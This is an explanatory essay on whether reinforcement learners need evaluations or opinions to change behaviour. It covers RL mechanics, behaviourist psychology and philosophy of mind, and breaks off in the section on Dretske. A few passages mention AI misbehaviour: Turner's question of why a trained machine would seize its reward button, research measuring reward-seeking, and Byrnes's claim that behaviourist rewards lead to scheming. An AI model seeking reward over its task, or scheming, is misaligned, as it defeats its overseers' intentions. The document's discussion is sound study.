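# Does a reinforcement learner need evaluations or opinions to change its behaviour? Behaviourist, mechanistic and evaluative readings

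## Background: how a reinforcement learner is trained, and the two ways of describing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program changes its behaviour by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. The program acts, other software scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning rule uses that number to alter the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. "Reward" is a technical term here and implies no pleasure or desire. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn. People often describe the process in terms of wants and goals, but disagree about whether that description is accurate and whether the learning depends on wants or goals at all.

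Suppose a robot is learning to put rubbish in a bin. Many people would describe one episode of its training like this. The robot wants reward. It sees a paper cup on the floor, remembers that binning cups has led to reward before, and decides to pick this one up. It drops the cup in the bin, gets its reward, and concludes that binning cups is a good idea, so it will be keener to do it next time.

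The same episode can also be described mechanistically. A camera image enters a neural network, which uses millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to compute a probability for each movement the robot could make. The control software draws one movement after another according to these probabilities, and the cup ends up in the bin. A separate program checks the bin and records a 1. A learning rule then uses the record of the episode and the 1 to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that makes the recorded movements more probable. For example, if the probability of reaching for the cup was 0.20 before the update, it might be 0.23 for the same image afterwards.

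Both descriptions fit everything an onlooker could have filmed. The second explains the change in behaviour without referring to wanting, remembering or concluding.

### The basic terms

A state is the situation the program faces, and an action is something it can do there. The policy, usually written π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s and produces the program's behaviour. Reward is a number that scores what happened at a given step.

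Most tasks take many steps, and an early action may matter only for what it makes possible later. So the mathematics works with the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards. Usually each later reward counts for a little less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the robot receives a small penalty for each step that does not finish the job, and γ is 0.9. The returns are easiest to work out backwards from the end, because each return equals the reward at that step plus γ times the next return.

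| Step | What happens | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot drives to the cup | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62 |
| 1 | Robot grasps the cup | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 |
| 2 | Cup drops into the bin | 1 | 1 |

Driving to the cup earned a penalty, but the return from that step is positive because of what came after.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of the discount factor, γ. The first is that agents may intrinsically care more about immediate reward than about distant reward. The second is that the episode may have a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending at any given step, so later rewards deserve less weight because they may never arrive. The third is that γ may simply be a tool that makes learning less noisy. Only the first interpretation attributes an attitude to the learner. Jensen notes that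 the third fits best with the common practice of training agents with discounting and then generally measuring their performance without it.

A value function is an estimate of the return to expect from a state or an action. The expected return is an average over possible episodes, whereas the return of 0.62 came from just one. Suppose the robot fumbles the last step in half of all episodes and gets 0 there instead of 1. The return from the start is then −0.19 in those episodes, and the expected return from the start is the average of 0.62 and −0.19, or 0.215. That average is a fact about the policy and its surroundings, whether or not anything in the robot computes it. But some component has to learn and store a value function. Much of the argument about evaluation in reinforcement learners depends on whether a given system has a value function and what the system uses it for.

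### Acting and learning

Two activities make up the training loop, and they can run on different clocks. While the robot acts, its policy turns states into movements and the parameters stay put. While it learns, a rule changes the parameters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes these as separate equations. Acting is a = π(z; θ), where z is the program's internal summary of what it has observed so far and θ stands for the parameters. Learning is

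θₜ = 𝒜(θₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ, rₜ)

where 𝒜 is the learning algorithm. Reward appears in the learning equation and not in the acting one. (A designer can choose to feed past rewards to the policy along with its other observations, and some do, but nothing in the scheme demands it.)

In language-model training the separation is often physical. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a model trained to reason, describes generators, which write answers; verifiers, which check the answers and return a reward; and trainers, which hold the main copy of the parameters and update it. The trainers then send the generators the new parameters, but not the rewards. The transfer takes under five seconds, and the generators keep writing during it, so an answer can begin under one version of the network and finish under the next.

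The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division, with the scoring software on a separate cluster of machines. When the software cannot score a response, the trainer receives a reward of zero, and the error message is added as text to the model's input for its next attempt. Information about how an attempt went can therefore reach the policy as text, whereas the reward of zero affects the policy only through its parameters. *DORA* (2026), which describes another such training system, reports that generating answers takes 50 to 80 per cent of each training step, so most of the running time goes on behaviour rather than learning.

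Engineers can also switch off learning after training by removing the scorer and the update rule. The robot then keeps binning cups without receiving any reward. The trained policy is separate from the procedure that shaped it, and "the agent" can mean either the policy alone or the two together.

The field has no settled usage of "agent". In one of the survey's diagrams, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal, but in the survey's formal definition of the standard problem, the environment sends the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) traces this kind of looseness to a general pattern in the field, which has an agreed mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.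 So "the agent evaluates outcomes" can be true if "agent" means the whole training apparatus, which includes a scorer, but false if it means the policy that training produces.

### Three families of method

How much evaluation the loop involves also depends on the algorithm. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sorts algorithms by whether they use a model of the environment, and divides the model-free ones into value-based and policy-optimisation methods.

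A value-based method learns a number for each action in each state, written Q(s, a), which estimates the return expected after taking that action. These numbers imply the policy, which is to take the action with the highest one. After each step, the learning rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. If the estimate for "grasp" is 0.50 and the target is 0.80, a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.53. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes real rubbish robots that work this way. Twenty-three of them moved misplaced waste into the correct bins in three office buildings. An episode scored 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 otherwise, so each Q-value could also be read as an estimated probability of success. At every step the software searched for the movement with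 the highest estimate, so the numbers ranked the robot's options and controlled its arm. The best version sorted about 84 per cent of misplaced objects in difficult test scenes.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions followed by high return more likely. This is how the robot in the opening example went from 0.20 to 0.23. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, learns only a policy. Its updates are noisy because a good action can precede a bad result by chance, so many variants add a critic, which stores a learned value function and uses it to guide changes to the policy. The critic usually helps compute the update but does not choose actions. Readers of Sam Ringer's essay *Models don't get reward* qualified its title by noting that the critic trains on the reward directly, even where the policy never receives it as an input. An engineer can therefore build two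 robots that behave alike, one trained with a stored estimate of value and one without.

Model-based methods learn to predict the state and reward that will follow an action, then use these predictions to plan. Jensen gives the example of a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where an ordinary step scores −1, the goal +50 and the cliff −100. For each possible move, a program that can predict one step ahead adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the square it would land on, then takes the move with the largest sum. It can avoid stepping off the cliff because it predicts the result. Model-based methods are the most natural to describe as weighing up outcomes, since the program represents an outcome and assigns it a number before it happens.

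These families overlap. A method with a critic learns both a policy and a value function, and a planner may use learned values to score the outcomes it predicts. Abel and colleagues remark that researchers struggle to define "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely, although a few exact definitions exist.

### The two readings, and three questions

On the evaluative reading, behaviour changes because the agent assesses outcomes and acts on the assessment. The robot would bin cups because it has come to rate doing so highly, or because it wants the reward that follows.

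On the mechanistic reading, behaviour changes because an update rule alters the system's parameters, regardless of what the system represents. The robot puts cups in the bin because earlier updates made those movements probable, and it does not need opinions about cups, bins or reward.

Evaluative phrasing is common in the technical literature. The survey introduces the reward function as something "the agent uses to measure the value of performing an action". *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Alex Turner, forcefully states the mechanistic reading, holding that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner, too, uses a rubbish-collecting machine. A person presses a button to deliver reward whenever the machine puts trash in a can. Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and then asks why the machine would ever want to seize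 the button. The change of wording shows that this motive needs an explanation, which the word "reward" had made seem unnecessary.

Turner later specified that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. This restriction matters because of how the office robots chose their movements. Turner writes freely of the network's thoughts and denies only that they aim, in general, at reward. The essay therefore differs from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement and gave inner attitudes no explanatory role.

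People who argue over the two readings are often answering different questions. One is whether learning requires evaluation, or whether reward can change behaviour in a system that contains none. This is a question about mechanisms, and one clear working example would be enough to show that it can.

A learning rule that needs no evaluations might still produce a network that makes them, if such networks score better. Only experiments on trained systems can show whether it did, because behaviour during training is a poor guide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known program that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, running right, seeking the coin and seeking reward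 would all have looked the same. Turner's essay suggests a way to distinguish such cases. It reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

The remaining question is which words describe these systems accurately. Everyone can agree that an office robot stores 0.53 for one movement and 0.41 for another, and that it makes the movement with the higher number. Whether the 0.53 is an evaluation, an opinion or merely a running estimate depends on the criteria for applying each term, and further measurements of the robot cannot settle the question until someone specifies those criteria.

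## What behaviourists claimed, and how a mechanistic reading differs

Long before anyone built a reinforcement learner, psychologists who studied animals argued over whether a learner has to judge its results. The rule they proposed closely resembles the one that trains the rubbish robot.

### From satisfaction to strengthening

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes whose doors opened when the cat worked a latch or a button, and put a piece of fish outside. Over repeated trials, the cats generally escaped sooner. According to *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, a recent paper on the history of these ideas, this convinced Thorndike that the cats had no sudden insight and that the learning was blind and automatic.

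In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) proposed the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by "satisfaction to the animal" become more firmly connected with the situation, so they are more likely to recur when it does. Under the same law, discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike also expected delay to slow or prevent learning. If four boxes opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turned the button, he thought the cat would learn prompt escape fastest from the first and almost certainly never from the last.

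Thorndike's law of effect defines a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. An observer can check this without knowing how the cat feels, so "satisfaction" need not mean that the cat repeats what got it out because it likes being out, which would be an evaluative reading. Thorndike also rejected the idea that needing a way out helps an animal to find one. In his account, the difficulty acts only as a stimulus, and relief only strengthens whichever connection produced it.

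Thorndike then guessed that each nerve cell keeps strong the connections that favour its own life processes, such as taking in food, and weakens those that hinder them. "The learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones," he concluded. Neuroscientists have not kept the details, but the mechanistic reading uses the same form of explanation, in which the cells follow a fixed rule and the cat's habits change as a result.

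B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist of the next generation, kept the idea that consequences strengthen behaviour but dropped the reference to satisfaction. In Skinner's standard experiment, a rat in a box presses a bar and a food pellet drops into a tray. The pellet counts as a reinforcer if rats press more after getting it, whether or not they enjoy it. Skinner's article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* treats "rewarding" as the everyday word for a consequence that makes further responding more probable, and "reinforcing" as the technical term.

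### Selection by consequences

Skinner's *Selection by Consequences* (1981) sets this idea in a wider theory about a kind of causation found only in living things, "or in machines made by living things". In natural selection, the best-known case, inherited traits vary, and those that help their bearers reproduce become common. Skinner held that reinforcement selects an individual's behaviour in the same way within a lifetime, and that cultures evolve when a practice helps the group that follows it solve its problems.

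The parallel with natural selection shows how behaviour could improve without anyone assessing it. When birds eat the pale moths on sooty trees, the moth population darkens over the generations without any moth evaluating colour. *Decoupling Design* applies the point to learning, saying that neither Thorndike nor Skinner regarded the animal as the intelligent agent that selects its own actions. Instead, the contingency, meaning the way food depends on the response, selects them.

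This leaves out the part of the cat that registers the arrival of food, without which food could not strengthen a response. The rubbish robot's scorer is a program separate from its policy. So the claim that the contingency selects the behaviour is easier to accept for the robot's policy than for a whole animal, whose nervous system has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones somewhere. The machinery for this may be very simple, but the moth comparison makes it easy to overlook that the animal needs it.

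Staddon, in *Behavior—Evolution Parallels*, calls Skinner's use of the Darwinian comparison rather superficial and says its main lesson is the importance of variation. That lesson applies directly to reinforcement learning, since reward can't strengthen a movement a robot never tries.

Skinner thought his theory left room for purpose. In a line quoted in *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences*, he called operant behaviour (behaviour shaped by its consequences) "the field of intention, purpose, and expectation". Another remark, "Selection replaces purpose", quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11* (2019), sounds like a rejection of purpose. The two are compatible if "purpose" refers to the behaviour's past consequences. The rat presses the bar "in order to get food" in the sense that pressing has brought food before.

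### What three kinds of behaviourist would say about opinions

Behaviourists disagreed about what to do with the mind, and the disagreement affects whether a learner can have opinions at all.

Methodological behaviourism is a rule about what psychologists should study. John Watson, who founded the school, limited psychology to observable behaviour. *Ambivalent Tolman*, a paper on one of his critics, quotes his manifesto, in which he wrote that "psychology must discard all reference to consciousness". A follower of this rule can believe that a cat has opinions about latches. The rule only keeps such opinions out of the science, so it isn't evidence that learners lack them.

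Skinner's own position, radical behaviourism, accepts inner events but counts them as more behaviour. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains it sympathetically in *Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans* (2011). If someone stays at home and says it was because, on reflection, they didn't want to go out to dinner, Skinner would accept that the reflection took place, but would want to explain both it and the staying in. On this view a learner may have opinions, but they are also products of its history, so an explanation that cites an opinion still has to explain the opinion.

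Alexander based the essay's title on the old joke that behaviourists were careful not to anthropomorphise humans, but meant it as advice. Someone who says that it snows in winter because snow prefers the cold has stopped looking for the cause of snow. Alexander thinks that "she ran from the wasp because she was scared" can stop an inquiry in the same way, and that her past encounters with wasps explain more. The essay describes a mind as an ecosystem of competing behaviours that run without any represented goal, like an imaginary robot from an earlier essay.

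The advice is good but incomplete, because "scared" can also be a provisional name for a bodily state that someone later measures, rather than the end of an inquiry. Alexander similarly says that behaviourism lost ground in the 1950s because new experiments could measure what happens inside the mind more directly, which made the ban on mental terms needlessly restrictive.

In *Is talking to yourself thinking?*, Howard Rachlin contrasts Skinner's view with teleological behaviourism, according to which mental words name patterns of outward behaviour over long periods. On this view, "thinking" can't mean talking silently to yourself, because that is hidden from others. By the same standard, a robot that has gone after cups for months, in many rooms and past many obstacles, may well have the opinion that cups belong in the bin, because having that opinion consists in behaving that way. A stored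 number marked "cups are good" would be irrelevant to whether the robot had the opinion if it made no difference to what the robot did.

Behaviourists of every kind refuse to explain a change in behaviour by appealing to opinions as inner states, but no version of behaviourism supports the unqualified claim that reinforced learners have no opinions. *The Search for Cognitive Terminology*, a study of psychology journal titles, reports that Skinner also thought mental terms got in the way of explanations that might succeed.

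### Chomsky's objection

Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended the theory to human speech. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked it in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Chomsky accepted Skinner's vocabulary in the laboratory, where everyone can see the bar and count the pellets, but objected when Skinner used the same words for ordinary life.

Skinner wrote that people talk to themselves because of the reinforcement they receive, and that a writer may get reinforcement from readers centuries later. His other examples included people who hear their own name when nobody has said it. In such cases the reinforcer may never reach the person, and may not exist. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a cover term for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" or "X wishes that Y were the case", and that it explained nothing and blurred the differences between wanting, liking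 and wishing.

Skinner's use of "stimulus" was also flawed. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, and Skinner would then have to name a different property. Since nobody can identify the stimulus until the person has spoken, the stimulus has moved from the outside world into the speaker's head. Chomsky called this "a complete retreat to mentalistic psychology".

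In his review, Chomsky also doubted that learning needs reinforcement in any sense strict enough to test. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart, and kept doing so efficiently, when the only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. A reinforcement theorist can explain this with a curiosity drive, but Chomsky objected that the only evidence for some such drives is the learning they are meant to explain.

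Chomsky thought the law of effect itself was a tautology. If a reinforcer is by definition whatever strengthens a response, then "reinforcers strengthen responses" can't be false. Skinner had already answered in 1938 that some stimuli strengthen responses and others don't, and that we have to discover which ones do. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl made this answer more exact. An experimenter who finds that pellets strengthen bar-pressing can predict that they will also strengthen some other response in some other apparatus, and the prediction could fail. This reply works for the laboratory, but it doesn't help much with the example of the writer supposedly reinforced by readers in a later century, because nobody has identified that reinforcer separately from the writing.

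Behaviourists also defended Skinner's book on speech. Kenneth MacCorquodale argued in 1970 that the book's central claim, that processes already demonstrated in the laboratory also govern talking, was a hypothesis that Chomsky had not shown to be false. That is fair, but Skinner's readers had taken the book to provide much more than an untested hypothesis.

The charge of circularity mostly doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. An engineer writes the scoring program before training starts, so anyone can look up the reward for an episode without first seeing how it affected behaviour. Reward in this sense can even fail to reinforce. If a critic predicted a return of 0.8 for a movement and the actual return was 0.5, a learning rule that compares the two will make the movement less likely, although the reward was positive. But Chomsky's complaint still applies when someone sees a finished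 system do something odd and says that training must have rewarded it, without checking the scores.

### Dennett moves selection inside the head

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that behaviourists had found an indispensable principle but put it in the wrong place. His 1975 essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" starts from the condition that a theory of intelligence must not rely on an inner part that is already intelligent, since that part would then need explaining. Trial and error meets this condition because one process produces candidates without information about which are good, another discards the failures, and neither has to be intelligent. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, describes the essay as an early step in Dennett's long defence of the idea that a generate-and-test process of this kind underlies every adaptive improvement.

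In Skinner's version, the test applied only to responses the animal had actually made. Yet people often act sensibly in situations they have never met. Dennett's solution was an "inner environment", a part of the system that gives feedback on candidate actions before the body acts. Kerr (2006), summarising the argument, notes that this feedback is faster and safer than feedback from the outside world, and likens it to artificial intelligence programs that generate possible solutions and test them against criteria.

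Jensen's grid-world program, which avoids the cliff by looking one step ahead, is a small example. It assesses outcomes before it acts, but it is made of simple parts. In other systems, the criteria for assessing outcomes may have come from earlier selection. Dennett's argument weakens the contrast between selection and evaluation, because an inner evaluator can be a product of selection and can also work by selecting.

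Dennett's claim about *every* improvement is harder to accept. Policy-gradient training tries out actions at random, which fits the pattern. But it uses calculus to compute which way to move each parameter, rather than trying random changes and keeping the ones that work. A defender could say that people arrived at the calculus by trial and error, but that claim is about the history of mathematics rather than the training run.

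### Opening the system

People who take a mechanistic reading agree with the behaviourists that reward can change a learner's behaviour without the learner holding a view about it. Behaviourists relate the change to the history of reinforcement, but a mechanistic reading also covers which parts of the system the update changed, and by how much.

A toy version of the rubbish robot shows what this adds. Suppose its decision to reach for an object depends on two detectors, one for whiteness and one for round rims, each with an adjustable weight. Both weights start at zero, and a fixed setting gives every object a 0.20 chance of being grabbed. The robot now reaches for a white paper cup, seen from the side so that the rim barely shows, and receives a reward of 1. A standard policy-gradient rule changes each weight in proportion to how active its detector was:

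change in weight = step size × reward × (1 − probability of reaching) × detector activity

With a step size of 0.2, the whiteness weight rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. The rim detector was only a fifth as active, so its weight rises by 0.032. Passing the new weights through the usual S-shaped function that turns a sum into a probability gives these results:

| Object | Whiteness | Rim | Chance of reaching before | Chance after |
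|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cup from the side | 1 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.228 |
| White napkin | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.227 |
| Green cup from above | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.205 |

The weights show that the robot is mostly learning to pick up white things, though an onlooker who saw only the training record, which contains one cup and one reward, might conclude that it is learning to pick up cups. Another robot with the same record but a more active rim detector would have learned something else. A behaviourist could find out what the first robot learned by offering it napkins, and would call the result stimulus generalisation. Someone who can read the weights can predict that result before the test. In a large network the prediction is much harder, because nobody labels the detectors in advance.

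Some behaviour analysts, as Skinner's successors call themselves, would rather study machines' behaviour than their internal mechanisms. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior Analysis* describes a robot that says "hello" to people and to rats, gets a response only from people, and eventually greets only people. The paper applies the terms for animal learning to this robot, but acknowledges that the robot's internal mechanisms may differ greatly from an animal's. In a 2025 blog post, the Association for Behavior Analysis International calls for experiments that put artificial systems on the reward schedules once used with rats and pigeons, to see whether the same patterns appear, such as the pause animals take after a reward when each reward requires a fixed number of responses.

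Such experiments could reveal regularities that nobody would think to look for in the parameters. But the post also argues that the principles by which an AI system changes with experience have to be worked out from its behaviour, because nobody programmed them directly. This is wrong for training by reward, since engineers write the update rule and can read it. But they don't write the behaviour that millions of updates produce, or any way of adjusting to new information that the network develops during training.

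The word "mechanistic" can be confusing here, because Skinner said that selection replaces explanations modelled on classical mechanics, and *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* argues that selection processes are not mechanistic at all. Both are contrasting selection with simple pushes and pulls. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* puts it better by treating selection as a historical explanation and distinguishing the ultimate causes of behaviour from the proximate ones. The robot's past rewards explain how it came to reach for white objects, while its present weights explain why it reaches for this napkin now. A full account needs both explanations.

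An investigator who examines the system's internals may also find opinions there. They might find a component that estimates how well things are going and steers the robot accordingly, and could then cite that component as a cause. Even supporters of the mechanistic reading sometimes use outward tests. Turner's essay on reward allows that an agent could be a "reward optimizer" without representing reward or searching for it, so long as it reliably makes the right choices, a definition Rachlin could have accepted.

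### Does internal state make the difference?

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, from perception to language. They distinguished this from behaviourism on the ground that a reinforcement learner can construct and use internal state. A robot with internal state can, for instance, remember a cup that has rolled out of view.

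Glukhov (2022) replied in *Reward is not enough* that even the most radical behaviourism permits internal state. Skinner wrote that "an organism behaves as it does because of its current structure". Stimuli and responses correspond to states and actions in reinforcement learning, and reinforcement and punishment correspond to rewards. Glukhov considers *Reward is enough* a modern, narrower form of radical behaviourism.

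Glukhov is right that Skinner allowed for inner states. The important difference from a mechanistic reading is that Skinner made little use of inner structure to explain behaviour. In the passage that Glukhov quotes, Skinner says that introspection can't reach most of this structure, and that for the moment psychologists must rely on a person's genetic and environmental history. A reinforcement learning engineer needs more than the history, because building a robot means deciding what it will remember and how its memory will affect its movements. The engineer can also save every parameter before and after an update, so Skinner's practical reason for relying on history doesn't apply to the robot.

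*Reward is enough* is closer to behaviourism in that it leaves the learner's internal machinery largely unspecified. It holds that pursuing reward would produce whatever machinery is useful. Two systems could fit this hypothesis equally well even if only one stored opinions about outcomes.

### Byrnes's "behaviorist" rewards

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "behaviorist" in another sense. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he applies the word to reward functions that depend only on outwardly visible actions and the state of the world. The scorer that checks whether a cup is in the bin is behaviourist in this sense. A scorer that encouraged exploration by adding reward whenever the robot's predictions were badly wrong would not be, because it would have to read those predictions from inside the robot. Byrnes counts such curiosity rewards among the few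 non-behaviourist reward functions in the technical literature, and believes that human social instincts also depend on signals read from inside the brain.

The label "behaviorist" describes what the reward function is based on, not whether the learner has an inner life. Byrnes, who admits that the name caricatures the behaviourist school, freely attributes desires and motives to systems trained this way. A "behaviorist" reward function could train a network that has many opinions, and Skinner's account of learning could also apply to a system whose rewards are internal.

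## What would count as an evaluation or an opinion

Whether the office robot's stored 0.53 counts as an evaluation depends on the sense of the word. It helps to separate five senses, because a system can fit one but not another.

### Five senses of "evaluation"

In the weakest sense, an evaluation is an *outside score*, a number that something other than the learner computes. The 1 that the program records after checking the bin is such a score for the episode. Engineers who train a system by reward nearly always supply one, so there is little room to dispute that this training usually involves evaluation in the weakest sense.

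A *single-use return estimate* is a number that the training software calculates for one update and then discards, as in the simplest policy-gradient methods.

A *stored value* is an estimate of return that the system keeps from one occasion to the next. A critic's stored values can guide learning without directly affecting which action the system chooses.

A *value used in choosing* is an estimate inside the policy of how good an action or outcome is, and the choice between actions depends on it. The office robots' values of 0.53 for one movement and 0.41 for another are examples. A network might also develop such an estimate during training, even if nobody designed it to.

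In the strongest sense, an evaluation is an *attitude*, such as a desire or an opinion. Events can satisfy a desire, an opinion can be mistaken, and whoever holds the attitude can revise it.

Numbers alone are not attitudes. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward, such as 7, gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses. The office robot would make the same choices if all its values doubled, to 1.06 and 0.82 for these two movements.

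Abel and Ho also describe a proof that some preferences about behaviour can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose a robot passes through corridor A and then corridor B, and its owner doesn't mind which side it keeps to, as long as it keeps to the same side in both. Keeping left throughout differs from "left in A, right in B" only in corridor B, so it earns more only if left earns more than right in B. But keeping right throughout earns more than "right in A, left in B" only if right earns more than left in B. These conditions can't both hold. The owner has a clear opinion about the robot's behaviour, but a scorer would need to remember what happened in A to convey it.

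### Hard cases

The table applies the four weaker senses to five simple systems, with two rubbish robots at the bottom for comparison.

| System | Outside score | Single-use estimate | Stored value | Value used in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Blue-minimizing robot | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Rat pressing a lever from habit | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
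| Chess program with a hand-written scoring rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubbish robot trained with REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | No | Not by design |
| Office robot that ranks its movements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a simple thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend depends on the temperature, but nothing in the device tracks how good that temperature is.

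The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Its receptors respond to the difference between the sugar level around it now and the level a few seconds ago. When the level is rising, the bacterium tends to swim for longer before tumbling, so over many runs it drifts towards the sugar. The rise resembles a value used in choosing, because it indicates that the current direction is good and affects what the bacterium does next. But the bacterium never compares directions or estimates what lies further ahead.

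A well-trained rat may go on pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Perhaps it still holds an old, high value for pressing. Or perhaps training strengthened the connection between the lever and the press without storing a value. The pressing fits both explanations. The experimenter supplies only food, so the rat has no outside score.

The chess program predicts the positions that could arise several moves ahead, gives each one a number, counting perhaps 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen, and plays the move with the best result against strong replies. It evaluates positions constantly, but if it never learns from its games, its way of playing never changes. The REINFORCE robot's behaviour does change, although it has no stored value, so a system can learn without evaluating in the stronger senses.

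### The blue-minimizing robot and eliminativism

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser whenever the blue in the image passes a threshold. An onlooker would say that the robot wants to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and always fires through the hologram. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms, but this doesn't change the robot's behaviour because the module doesn't control the laser.

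Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its builders had a goal, but the program contains none of it. "Blue-minimizer" is an onlooker's summary that works only in ordinary surroundings. Alexander thinks that adding exceptions for holograms and lenses to this summary would be like overfitting a curve.

The essay is the first in a series that applies the same idea to people, which leads towards eliminativism, the view that everyday mental terms such as "goal" and "belief" don't refer to anything real and that an accurate science would drop them. But a reductionist accepts that goals exist and tries to identify them with something in the brain or the program.

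Alexander is right about this robot, whose whole program the reader knows, but the example is weaker evidence about learners. One commenter, Wei Dai, proposed a second robot with the same behaviour. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot does use a value to choose its actions, yet it would probably fire uselessly at the hologram too, because its model doesn't include projectors. Failing the hologram test therefore doesn't show that a robot lacks a goal, since a robot with a goal and a poor model of the world can fail in the same way.

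A goal can be real without being a line of code. A traffic jam is nothing more than cars and their positions, but it still explains why someone was late. Attributing a goal to Alexander's robot adds nothing, though, because the threshold rule already explains everything the goal would.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can predict successfully, and most efficiently, by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires (Lancaster University, *The Intentional Stance*). The definition doesn't depend on whether the system "really" has them.

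*Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance. One decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires. In what Dennett calls the design stance, one instead assumes that the object will behave as its designers intended. A person playing against a chess program can't work through its code during the game, but can safely assume that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen. Dennett argues that the intentional stance gives good predictions where the other methods are too laborious to use.

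Using the stance, we would predict that Alexander's robot will attack the projector in the hologram room, because a rational agent that wanted to get rid of blue would do so. That prediction is poor, and someone who knows the robot's program can make a better one.

Critics object that the definition lets in too much. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers Dennett's claim that we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat and say it closed its switch because it felt cold, wanted to be at 65 degrees and thought the switch would help. Bennett responds with a unity condition, which requires such explanations to unite episodes that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and physiology is unlikely to find anything that unites all these episodes and only these, but "It was after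 food" does. A thermostat's switching already has a single mechanical explanation, so talk of wanting adds nothing.

The same condition gives a sensible test for a robot that collects rubbish. If a whiteness detector explains every reach the robot makes, saying "it wants cups in the bin" adds nothing to the explanation. The phrase becomes useful if the robot also opens doors, moves chairs and waits for people to pass, and all these actions have in common is that they help cups reach the bin.

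On Dennett's account, the evaluative and mechanistic readings can both be true, since either can be used to predict the same system's behaviour. But this gives opinions no special role in learning. The REINFORCE robot would acquire opinions by becoming good at its job, after the weight changes had improved its behaviour.

### Dretske: how learning could create a belief

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted beliefs to explain behaviour as well as help an onlooker make sense of it. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his problem with a man who goes to the kitchen because he thinks there is beer in the fridge. Neuroscience can in principle explain every muscle contraction on the way, so it is unclear what is left for the belief to explain.

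Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Suppose a garage door opens whenever the day gets hot. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. The structuring cause explains why the heat opens the door rather than doing something else. It includes the reason someone wired the thermostat to the door and not to the furnace, perhaps to cool the house or let the dog out.

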